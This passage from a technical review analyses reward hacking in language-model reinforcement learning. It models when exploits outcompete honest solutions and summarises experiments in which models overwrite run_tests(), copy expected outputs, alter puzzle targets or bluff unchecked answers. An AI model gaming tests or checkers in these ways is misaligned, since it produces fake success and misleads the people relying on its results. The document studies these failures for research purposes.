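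Suppose the best action is an exploit that passes 90 percent of the time and initially appears in 1 percent of answers. A sound method that passes 60 percent of the time makes up 20 percent of answers, and a poor method that passes 2 percent of the time makes up the rest. The average pass rate is about 0.145. The exploit's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.755, or about 0.0076, while the sound method's rises at 0.2 × 0.455, or 0.091, about 12 times as fast.

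When training follows the exact gradient, the exploit's share of answers rises to about 1.3 percent while the poor method declines. The exploit's share then falls to about 0.6 percent by the time the sound method produces 95 percent of answers. It starts rising again only once the poor method has almost vanished, and a real run may well end before then. Someone who saw the exploit rate halve would naturally conclude that training disfavors the exploit, even though *k* exceeded *s* throughout.

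### Onset in 325 training runs

Deng and colleagues measured how long takeovers last. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, in 325 GRPO runs that produced more than 19 million answers. The runs covered 33 recipes, which varied the task order, the number of answers per task, the learning rate and other settings. In 305 runs the model could replace run_tests(), and in the other 20 it could pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the prompt. A pass by either route earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5.

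Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the checker. If a run never reaches that share, its onset is set to the final step. In the runs with printed examples, an answer counted as an exploit only if it passed every example and failed every other test, which excludes partly correct programs that miss only some cases.

The starting exploit rate predicted onset poorly. A model that exploited more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the halfway mark than one that exploited less. This is consistent with the approximation 1/(*e*(*k* − *s*)), which depends on *k* − *s* as well as *e*, and the learning rate determines how many steps a unit of time takes. But the same starting model also reached onset at very different times under different recipes, and onset varied even between repeated runs of one recipe. For eight recipes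 with ten runs each, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 24 percent on average.

One of those eight recipes used a learning rate less than half the usual one, and its error was exactly zero. Most likely, none of its runs reached onset, so all of them got the same final step. A lower learning rate makes the incentive work more slowly but doesn't change whether *k* exceeds *s*.

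With printed examples, many early answers were ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples. Programs with the example outputs copied in were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. A wrong algorithm passes the examples partly by luck, whereas copied outputs pass whenever the model copies them correctly, so the rarer behavior presumably had the higher *k*.

To predict onset, the researchers built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else for each task. At each step it draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities for all tasks, so a rewarded exploit on one task can make exploits more likely on another. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict onset for the large model's eight recipes. Its median onset was off by 11 percent on average, less than half the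 error from five real runs of the same recipe. So some of what the starting rate doesn't capture, including how exploits spread between tasks, seems regular enough to learn.

### More answers per task

Exploitation also began earlier when the model wrote more answers to each task. Deng and colleagues tested 16, 32 and 64 answers per task, with 16 tasks per step. They attribute the result to discovery, because a rare exploit is more likely to turn up and earn a reward when there are more answers. If the model tries an exploit once in 1,000 answers, the chance that a step contains at least one attempt is 23 percent with 16 answers per task, 40 percent with 32, and 64 percent with 64.

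Discovery can't be the whole explanation if only the average update matters. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, going from 16 to 64 answers per group raises the average pull toward the exploit by only about 5 percent, because each answer then counts for less. With the division, the same increase roughly doubles the average pull of passes when they are so rare that each is alone in its group. But a typical run can differ from the average. With few answers, many runs go a long time without an exploit and a few find one early, which can delay the median onset.

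### Easy tasks first

Ordering tasks from easy to hard is common, and in these experiments it led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to correct answers becoming scarce once the hard tasks begin.

The one-choice model predicts instead that starting with easy tasks delays onset. According to the formula for *T*, an exploit that starts at 1 percent takes over once the gaps *k* − *s* add up to 108, whatever order they come in, and easy tasks have the smallest gaps. The result must therefore come from something the one-choice model leaves out. Perhaps a model trained on hard tasks early learns to solve some of them before the exploit becomes common, which can't happen if *s* is fixed.

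The researchers counted correct solutions with a harmful run_tests() as exploits, which suggests another possibility. On easy tasks such answers pass anyway, so training could reinforce the habit of writing run_tests() along with good solutions, and the model would then bring that habit to the hard tasks. The basic orders they compared were random, easy tasks first, and tasks where the starting model exploited most placed first or last. They didn't include a hardest-first order, which would have been the natural test of this explanation.

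Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that exploits can spread alongside good work. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge that graded answers by a written list of criteria, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen feature. Over the first 60 steps, they measured how strongly the feature was associated with good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, when the feature was the use of certain favored words, its odds of appearing were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in poor ones, and exploitation began at step 116. When the feature was self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. Across six runs, exploitation mostly started later when the ratio was lower, but six runs are few, and other differences between the features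 could explain the pattern.

The order of tasks had a large effect, whatever the cause of the easy-first result. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to pick four hand-designed orders of the same tasks and ran them. On average, onset came almost twice as late as with the four basic orders. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct answers without an exploit, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The mix of difficulties was the same in all eight orders, so it can't account for the difference.

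### Models that didn't find the exploit

Some researchers tried to produce exploitation and mostly failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. The easiest checker accepts any program that contains a particular comment. Each problem included a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

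The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of turns. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. The gap overstates the exploitation, because many of the answers in it were honest attempts with bugs that the thin tests missed.

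A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the models could exploit but seldom tried. EleutherAI trained several models on 371 worked examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5 percent. The researchers suspect that seldom trying exploits also explains why reinforcement learning was slow. The evidence for this link is indirect because the two experiments used Qwen models of different sizes.

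In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute ran a closer comparison, keeping the flaws the same and varying only what the model knew about them. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming contest problems with three loopholes in the checker. They had removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, so honest success should have been fairly low.

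In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to exploit them under most settings of the KL penalty. In another version, the prompt did not describe the loopholes, but the researchers had first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents that did. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the checker in both runs. Neither GPT-OSS model did in either run, although tests showed that the models had learned about the loopholes from the documents. When the researchers combined the documents with the first prompt, all four models learned to exploit the checker.

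The checker and the problems were the same in each case, so the reward favored the exploit just as much when the GPT-OSS models failed to learn it. Knowing about a loophole evidently wasn't enough to make them try it. The description in the prompt may also have helped the models carry out the exploit, which would raise *k* as well as *e*. But a failure to exploit without the description can't mean that solving the problems honestly earned more reward.

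### One percent of the fine-tuning data

Earlier training can determine whether the exploit is common enough to spread. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles, each consisting of two Python files. One puzzle is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. The first file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the second holds the test. The model returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, replace the test with one that always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach.

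With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to exploit this, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept every answer that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were exploits that o4-mini had produced without being asked when it couldn't find a correct solution.

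After fine-tuning, the models still exploited in almost none of their answers, but during reinforcement learning two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at exploiting in 80 to 90 percent of them. The form of the exploit also came from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the test in almost every exploit, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its own exploit without these examples, always changed the target. On the puzzle above, it changed 57 to 175, a number it could make.

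As a control, Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again in the same way. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout, and the model eventually solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. A test that always passes works on every puzzle, provided the model returns the files in the right format, so *k* was presumably close to 1 and higher than *s* throughout the run. Adding fewer than 200 examples of exploits before training was enough to make the model cheat, so the near-zero rate without them did not show that it lacked an incentive.

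The response differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B's exploitation rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the exploits, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed below 20 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 answers, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. Llama-3.2-3B now reached about 80 percent exploitation with every mixture, though more slowly with the 5 percent mixture. Its earlier resistance therefore seems to have been partly due to how rarely it tried the exploit. The starting rate can also affect the level of exploitation a model reaches, at least within a run of limited length. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent mixture, and at 45 percent or more with the others.

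### Less exploitation on harder problems

*Countdown-Code* also contains a result that goes against the usual argument. Khalifa and colleagues took models trained on the puzzle and, without further training, tested them on HumanEval, a fairly easy set of programming problems, and a harder set from LeetCode. The models could see up to three of each problem's tests. A language model judged which answers just exploited those visible tests, for instance by copying in their expected outputs.

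| Model after training on the puzzle | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the answers that passed the visible tests. All three models exploited less on the harder set. The researchers suggest that difficult problems also make exploits harder to carry out, which would mean *k* falls along with *s*. That is plausible for an exploit that must reproduce particular outputs, but less plausible for one that always returns the same thing.

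The models received no reward on either set, so the comparison is weak evidence about which behavior training would favor there. It measures how readily a habit learned on one task carries over to others. The habit may have carried over better to HumanEval, whose problems differ from the LeetCode ones in more than difficulty. Still, if models try an exploit less often on hard problems, a larger gap between *k* and *s* applies to fewer attempts. For a rare exploit, a fourfold drop in *e* would more than cancel a threefold rise in the gap.

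### Not found or not favored

In two of the eight judge experiments by Wang and colleagues, no exploitation emerged. The bonus was for blessing phrases in the instruction-following data in one, and for a particular format in answers to health questions in the other. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare there. When asked to produce them, the model managed the phrases 99 percent of the time and the format 66 percent of the time, so it was able to collect the bonus. Unless the feature lowered the rest of the score by more than the bonus, using it would have earned more reward, and the model hadn't tried it enough.

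Sampling the starting model more heavily helps, but only up to a point. If *n* answers contain no exploit, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). In later work, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and sampled it at intervals. For four kinds of exploit, nearly 4,000 answers contained no example at any of the first three checkpoints. That puts the rate below about 0.075 percent, which would still allow an attempt about every five steps in a run with 256 answers per step. By the last checkpoint, the model exploited in 44 percent of its answers to those problems. Training on examples drove that growth, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found the same exploits, only that thousands of clean answers don't rule them out.

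EleutherAI also tried to estimate rare exploit rates without waiting for exploits to appear. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that pointed toward an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were usually hundreds to 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, so a search for deliberate cheating missed them.

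If the model has tried an exploit often enough to measure *k*, a low exploit rate is good evidence that training disfavors it. An exploit that appears in 1 percent of answers is tried about 770 times in 300 steps of 256 answers each. If about 30 percent of those attempts pass, the standard error of *k* is less than two percentage points. Comparing *k* with *s* on the same tasks is more direct than waiting to see whether the exploit spreads, and it avoids mistaking slow growth for a lack of incentive.

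If the record shows no attempts at the exploit, researchers have to test the incentive by getting the model to try it, either through the prompt or with a few fine-tuning examples, and then running the same training. If the model comes to use the exploit reliably, it hadn't found it before. If the exploit becomes rarer over a long enough run in which the model keeps trying it, training favors honest work on those tasks. This test works only for exploits the researchers already know about.

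## Exploits that work on some tasks and not others

The answer that replaces run_tests() passes on every problem in its set because the same faulty checker grades them all. Many flaws affect only some tasks. If one task's tests omit the case that would expose an exploit and another task's tests include it, the exploit earns reward only on the first task. Availability, *u*, is the share of training tasks on which the checker accepts a given exploit. When *u* is below 1, the effect of difficulty depends on which tasks have the flaw and whether the model can distinguish them from the rest.

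### Two halves of a training set

Suppose half the tasks in a training set are easy (honest success rate *s* = 0.8) and half are hard (*s* = 0.05). An exploit passes 90% of the time on tasks where the checker has a flaw, and never on the others. In case A the flaw affects only the hard tasks, and in case B only the easy ones. The table gives the exploit's success rate minus the honest success rate.

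| | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: flaw in the hard tasks | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.9 − 0.05 = +0.85 | +0.025 |
| Case B: flaw in the easy tasks | 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.10 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | +0.025 |

If the model has one general tendency to exploit, which applies to all tasks alike, only the average matters, and the two cases give the same push. Writing *s̄* for the average honest success rate, the average gap is

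$$u\,k - \bar{s} = 0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.425 = 0.025$$

This formula doesn't depend on where the flaws are. In both cases the model gradually shifts toward exploiting on every task, including the half where the exploit never works.

A model with a separate tendency for each half behaves very differently. In case A it learns to exploit the hard tasks and stay honest on the easy ones, as the usual argument predicts. In case B it learns the reverse. The final results, counting every honest pass as a solved task, are:

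| Policy | Pass rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Always exploits, either case | 45% | 0% |
| Exploits only the flawed half, case A | 85% | 40% |
| Exploits only the flawed half, case B | 47.5% | 2.5% |

In case B, reward rises by five points but the share of tasks solved falls by 40 points, because the exploit replaces work that would mostly have succeeded. In case A, the share solved falls very little, since the model could hardly solve the hard tasks anyway. Each tendency is trained on only half the tasks, so growing from 1 to 50 percent takes about 254 units of time on the hard half in case A and 2,160 on the easy half in case B. With one general tendency, it takes about 4,300 in either case.

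The tie between the two cases also depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to tasks with very low or very high pass rates. With groups of eight and an exploit that is still rare, the average push becomes about 0.21 in case A and 0.04 in case B. Standard GRPO therefore favors exploitation more when the flaws are in the hard tasks, even if the model can't tell the tasks apart.

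If the hard tasks in case B become impossible, *s* on those tasks falls from 0.05 to 0. For a model with one tendency, the average gap doubles to 0.05 and exploitation grows faster on every task. A model with separate tendencies gains nothing by exploiting the hard tasks, because the exploit doesn't work on them. So difficulty predicts exploitation if the flaws are in the hard tasks, or if the model can't tell which tasks have flaws. If it can't tell, exploitation depends on the average difficulty of the whole set and reaches easy and secure tasks too.

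How well a model can tell the tasks apart depends on the information in the prompt. In case A, it only has to notice that a problem looks hard. But the prompt may contain no sign of a missing test case, and then the model can learn about the flaw only from rewards on that task.

### How an update on one task reaches another

Real models fall between one tendency and many separate ones, because the same parameters produce the answers to every task. After a small change Δθ in the parameters, the log-probability of answer *y* on task *x* changes by about

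$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Policy gradient computes Δθ by summing gradient × (reward − baseline) over the answers to all the tasks. An answer to another task therefore affects *y* through the dot product of the two answers' gradients. Rewarding one answer raises the probability of the other if their gradients point in similar directions, and has no effect on it if they are at right angles.

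Li, Pandey and Chen use this decomposition in *Wrong the Same Way* to work out what happens to an exploit that is the same text on every task. Suppose the current pass rate is *V* on all tasks. Where the checker accepts the exploit, its advantage is 1 − *V*, and where the checker rejects it, −*V*. Each task's contribution also has a weight, which is the model's probability of producing the exploit there times the dot product. Let *W* be the sum of these weights over all *N* tasks, and $u_{\text{eff}}$ the share of that sum on tasks where the exploit passes. The part of the change that comes from this shared text is then

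$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(\text{exploit}\mid x)=\frac{W}{N}\,(u_{\text{eff}}-V)$$

With equal weights, $u_{\text{eff}}$ equals *u*. An exploit that works on 30 percent of tasks then becomes more common while the model's pass rate is below 30 percent, and less common once it is above. Failures on the tasks that reject the exploit make it less likely on every task, including those where it works. This is the same as the one-tendency comparison for an exploit that is rare and always passes where the flaw exists.

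Other tasks help or harm a correct answer much less than an exploit, because the right answer to one problem is usually wrong for the next. In the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their runs, the grid-coloring problem with copied outputs was the most likely to spread exploitation to other problems.

### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li, Pandey and Chen tested the effect of availability with the same tiny network and 64 multiplication problems that they used to study KL penalties. Every answer is a two-digit string, and on each problem the checker accepts the correct product and one designated string out of the 99 wrong ones. They varied how many problems shared the same designated string, from one to all 64. The checker's error rate is the same in every version because each problem always has exactly one wrong answer that passes.

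The researchers first trained the network on examples that included a small share of the accepted wrong strings. It then answered about 44 percent of problems correctly, and exploits made up 12.8 percent of rewarded answers, averaged over problems. Next, they ran reinforcement learning for 400 steps, with ten runs per version. They chose the learning rate (the size of each update) as a developer might, using the smallest one whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best.

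When each wrong string worked on only one problem, the exploit share fell to 2.5 percent and accuracy rose to 97.4 percent. When one string worked on every problem, the exploit share ended at an average of 16.0 percent and accuracy at 84.0 percent. The exploit share in those ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent, with a median of 11 percent, slightly below the starting share. At this learning rate, training suppressed the narrow exploits but mostly did not suppress the universal one, which grew substantially in only some runs.

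Larger steps changed that. The table shows the change in the exploit share, in percentage points, with Adam, a widely used optimizer.

| Learning rate | Each string works on one problem | One string works on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

The universal exploit ends with a higher share than the narrow ones in every row, so wider availability consistently favors the exploit. Whether either kind ends above its starting share depends on the learning rate. With the universal exploit, runs at the last three learning rates all end with almost perfect reward, so the reward alone doesn't indicate whether the exploit's share rose by 3 points or by 87.

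The pattern also appeared with other training methods. With sampled GRPO in groups of eight, the change ranged from −10.3 points for narrow exploits to +66.3 for the universal one, crossing zero at an availability of about 0.27. With plain gradient descent, it crossed zero at about 0.07, and by the end of training with the universal exploit, every rewarded answer used that exploit and accuracy was zero.

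To check that sharing parameters caused this, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the starting network and trained each copy only on that problem. Exploitation then barely depended on how many problems the exploit worked on. With the universal string, the separate copies reduced the exploit share by 9 points and kept 95.9 percent accuracy. Sharing lowered the typical odds of the exploit against the correct answer to a bit over a third of their level in the separate copies for the narrowest exploits, and raised them about eightfold for the universal one.

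The starting networks also differed between versions, because the initial training had taught each one to produce a wrong string mainly on the problems where the checker would accept it. In a further experiment, the researchers started every run from the same network, which produced the same wrong string about equally often on all problems, and changed only the problems on which the checker accepted it. Training then suppressed the exploit at every availability below 1, even when the checker accepted the string on half the problems.

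The formula explains the difference. In the first experiment, when a quarter of the problems accepted a string, about 68 percent of the network's probability on that string was already on those problems, compared with about 25 percent in the frozen network. The first network already partly distinguished the problems where the exploit worked, so rejections on other problems did less to suppress it. A count of flawed tasks is therefore incomplete without a measure of where the model tends to try the exploit.

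The formula describes only part of the update. Under plain gradient descent, the effects it leaves out are about as large as those it includes, and its sign matched the exact effect of other problems in 93 percent of averages over problems but only 70 percent of measurements on individual problems. The exploits were also planted, and answers were only two digits long. In a language model, two exploits can share a method without sharing any text, and nobody has yet measured $u_{\text{eff}}$ there.

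### Two repairs of equal size

The same network shows why the number of errors in a checker is a poor guide to which ones to fix. Li, Pandey and Chen prepared a starting network with two kinds of exploit, one wrong string that worked on all 64 problems and a different extra string for each problem. One repair made the checker reject the universal string, and the other made it reject all 64 individual strings. Each repair removes 64 accepted wrong answers, counted as problem-answer pairs, so an audit of the checker would rate the two repairs equally.

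At the learning rate chosen based on reward, accuracy was 98.7 percent with the universal string removed and 90.9 percent with the individual strings removed, a gap of 8 points. At three times that rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed at 97 percent or higher in all these runs, so a developer who chose the worse repair would not have seen the problem from the reward.

Parameter sharing doesn't explain the whole gap. A policy with separate parameters for each problem still had a gap of 6 points, because the starting network produced the two kinds of exploit at different rates. If the two causes add up, sharing accounts for 32 points at the higher learning rate and about 2 at the lower one, where the uncertainty range includes zero.

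In a separate comparison, the researchers varied availability and the number of wrong answers accepted per problem, each by a factor of eight. Availability explained 43 percent of the variation in how the odds of exploiting changed, and the number of wrong answers accepted explained 12 percent.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Error rates are even less informative when errors come from different processes. One checker might accept each wrong answer independently with a 20 percent chance. Another might always accept one particular kind of wrong answer and reject every other kind. The two can have the same error rate on a sample of answers, but only the second has an exploit the model can learn.

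With purely random errors, the crossing point disappears. As before, let *p* be the share of honest attempts that solve the task, *a* the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers, and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An exploit is then just another wrong answer, so *k* = *f*, and

$$s-k = p\,a+(1-p)\,f-f = p\,(a-f)$$

Honest work earns more at every level of difficulty, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones and the model sometimes solves the task. The difference between those two acceptance rates, *a* − *f*, is Youden's index, a standard measure of how informative a test is. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, noise mainly affects the speed of learning while this index is positive. On hard tasks *p* is small, so training still favors honest work, but slowly.

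Experiments with random errors mostly agree. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result in a group. They redrew this noise each time a problem came up in training. Ignoring caps on update size, a 20 percent chance of inversion shrinks the average update by 40 percent without changing its direction. At every rate tested up to 20 percent, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the score without noise. The 95 percent interval at 20 percent extends to a loss of 2.9 points, so the result doesn't rule out some harm at that rate.

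Plesner and colleagues state that their random noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots. They also tried two language models as judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With the larger judge, the score on real tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when training on the real tests. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Random noise doesn't usually produce that pattern, but each judge was run only once, and nobody identified what the trained model had learned to do.

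Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested repeatable checker errors by training two language models to add long decimal numbers. The models got about a fifth of the sums right at first and nine in ten after training with a correct checker. Random checker errors at moderate rates delayed learning but barely changed final accuracy. Repeatable rejections of correct answers had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections.

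Repeatable acceptances did more harm. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy plateaued below its usual level. In another, it accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy collapsed almost to zero. Both exploits passed every time on every task, so *k* and *u* were 1 for each. The results differed because models that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly, while models that wrote "python" produced code they couldn't run and then invented its output.

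Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. They measured how common each phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while those associated with correct answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers became less common during training, even though the checker accepted every answer that contained them. Correct methods presumably grew faster and displaced them, as can happen to a rare exploit even when it has the highest success rate.

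A checker with a lower overall error rate can even produce worse results. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct number on either side, accuracy leveled off. Accepting close answers on only one side meant fewer checker errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for the larger model. The researchers suggest that this taught the models to aim too high or too low.

They also tried switching to a correct checker on some training steps, which made the exploit unavailable on those steps. Using the correct checker on one step in ten prevented a plateau in most runs that would otherwise have reached one. With the harmful "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took a correct checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which passes both checkers.

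### Where real checkers have flaws

Checker flaws in real training sets are unevenly spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured them on a set of short Python problems that come with about three tests each. The study sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model, then ran those that passed on a larger set of about 105 tests per problem. About two thirds of the problems showed no flaw. During training, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger set on problems with a measured flaw, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

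Difficulty added almost nothing to this prediction once the measured flaw was included. In a regression on both, the coefficient was 0.896 for the flaw and −0.049 for difficulty. The two aren't fully independent, because the study measures a flaw by the share of passing programs that are wrong, and that share tends to be higher when the model rarely finds a correct program.

Most of these wrong programs look like honest mistakes that weak tests missed, so they count toward *s* rather than *k*. On the problem with the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another. A detailed audit in one of the three model families confirmed that just under half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger tests were wrong. Many of the others failed because the larger tests were faulty.

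Li, Pandey and Chen hypothesize that low availability may explain why training didn't make these errors more common. Training did amplify the arithmetic-puzzle exploit that replaced the test and worked on every puzzle, but the two settings also differ in many other ways.

Better tests can reduce the unevenness without removing it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests to 257 problems reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.27 to 2.11 percent, and the number of problems where more than 5 percent of them passed from 81 to 27. The new tests also rejected more of the known correct solutions on 134 problems. Repairing a checker can therefore lower honest success as well as exploit success, and *k* − *s* shrinks only if exploit success falls by more.

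*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined larger coding tasks, using 49 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write changes that pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as exploitable only if a passing change also behaved differently from the reference fix on extra inputs. Eleven tasks (22.4 percent) met this criterion.

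The figure depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. Both models had seen the first lines of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 reached 32.0 percent. Availability can therefore rise as a model improves, even if the checker stays the same. The 49 tasks come from only two projects, so these rates may not be typical of coding tasks in general.

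Rajan also examined answers that had passed and gone into training data. A language model judged 6.9 percent of 873 such answers from one public set to be wrong fixes, and 5.4 percent of 485 from a second set. These are shares of accepted answers, so they don't measure how many tasks have a flaw. Many of the wrong fixes were incomplete repairs rather than attempts to fool the tests.

The clearest exploits in the audit were each specific to one task. One change set security options only for the exact file names that appear in the test. Another, from the training data, recognized the random numbers the test would use and returned answers from a stored table. Either change would fail on another task, so its availability is close to the minimum. The habit behind them, writing special cases for whatever the tests check, works on many more tasks. If training strengthens that habit, exploitation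 could spread to more tasks even though no single exploit works on many of them.

Researchers disagree about whether flaws are concentrated in hard tasks. Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less complete as coding problems get harder, which would make training sets resemble case A. Rajan's sample looks closer to case B. Across 134 systems with public results, the average pass rate was 63.5 percent on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit in its first run and 25.7 percent on the others. Most of the gap remained among tasks that people had rated equally difficult.

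But that is weak support for case B. A task counts as exploitable only if the attacker can get something past its tests, and nearly all the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all were also exploitable. Weak tests also raise the pass rate directly by accepting wrong changes. To decide between the two cases, we would need each task's rate of correct solutions, excluding wrong changes that passed weak tests.

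## When honest success improves during training

The one-choice model holds the honest success rate *s* fixed, but the purpose of training is to raise *s*. Suppose an exploit passes 70 percent of the time and an honest attempt passes 60 percent of the time. Training favors the exploit at first, but the honest attempts that pass still teach the model to solve more tasks. If *s* rises above 70 percent while honest attempts are still common, training starts to favor them over the exploit. If honest attempts become rare before then, the model gets too little practice to raise *s* that far.

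Results that assume fixed success rates can't describe training in which honest success improves. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that when two kinds of success earn equal rewards, the average GRPO update eventually moves all probability to the kind that the model obtains more reliably, from any starting point. In their example, an option that earned its reward about 91 percent of the time started out nine times as common as one that always earned its reward. The less reliable option became more common at first, but the reliable one eventually replaced it. Rad and colleagues also assumed that the checker's acceptance rates were constant when they derived their rule.

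In an older branch of theory, payoffs can change. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) analyzes repeated choices among options whose expected payoff never falls. In the "rested" version, an option's payoff changes only when the learner picks it. Honest attempts resemble these options because a model gets better at solving tasks mainly by trying to solve them.

### The race in the one-choice model

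Suppose practice raises *s* toward a ceiling *S*, at a speed proportional to the share of honest attempts, with a constant β for how fast the model learns. The exploit rate *e* changes as before:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\beta(1-e)(S-s),\qquad \frac{de}{dt}=e^2(1-e)^2(k-s)$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time. The exploit rate peaks when *s* reaches *k*, and integrating up to that moment gives

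$$\left[\ln\frac{e}{1-e}-\frac1e\right]_{e_0}^{e_{\text{peak}}}=\frac1\beta\left[(k-s_0)-(S-k)\ln\frac{S-s_0}{S-k}\right]$$

The table uses invented numbers: *k* = 0.7, *S* = 0.9 and β = 0.01.

| Honest success at the start | Peak exploit rate, starting from 10% | Peak exploit rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 1.2% |

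With *s* fixed, the exploit would take over in every row. When *s* can improve, the exploit in the middle column shows only a small bump at a starting success of 0.5 but takes over almost completely at 0.3. In the right-hand column, the exploit is so rare that honest success overtakes it long before it can spread.

In theory, honest success eventually overtakes the exploit even in the bottom row, because *e* never quite reaches 1. But when *e* peaks, only about one answer in 900 is an honest attempt, so the model improves at about a thousandth of full speed, and a training run of ordinary length would end before that happened. Honest success also can't overtake the exploit unless *S* exceeds *k*, so it never will if an exploit always passes.

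### A bluff with a sure payment

*Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, tests the race in training. In one of its tasks, a model reads a Python function and answers either CORRECT, or BUGGY with an input on which the function fails. One buggy function computes the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression using *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. Given a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so those inputs are a valid counterexample.

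A test can confirm a counterexample, but no set of tests can fully confirm that a program is correct. The reward is therefore *b* for answering CORRECT, which is not checked, *r* for a counterexample that works, and zero for one that doesn't. On a buggy program, answering CORRECT is a bluff that exploits the missing check, and submitting a counterexample is an honest attempt. If counterexamples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt has an expected reward of *pr*, while the bluff always gets *b*.

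Dividing both by *r* gives the familiar comparison, with *s* = *p* and *k* = *b*/*r*. The ratio *pr*/*b* is then *s*/*k*, and the crossing point is at *pr*/*b* = 1. (Here *k* measures the size of a sure payment, not a chance of passing, so it can be above 1.)

The comparison also follows from GRPO's advantages. If *j* of the *n* answers to a buggy program are bluffs, the group's expected average reward is (*jb* + (*n* − *j*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting it from each expected reward gives

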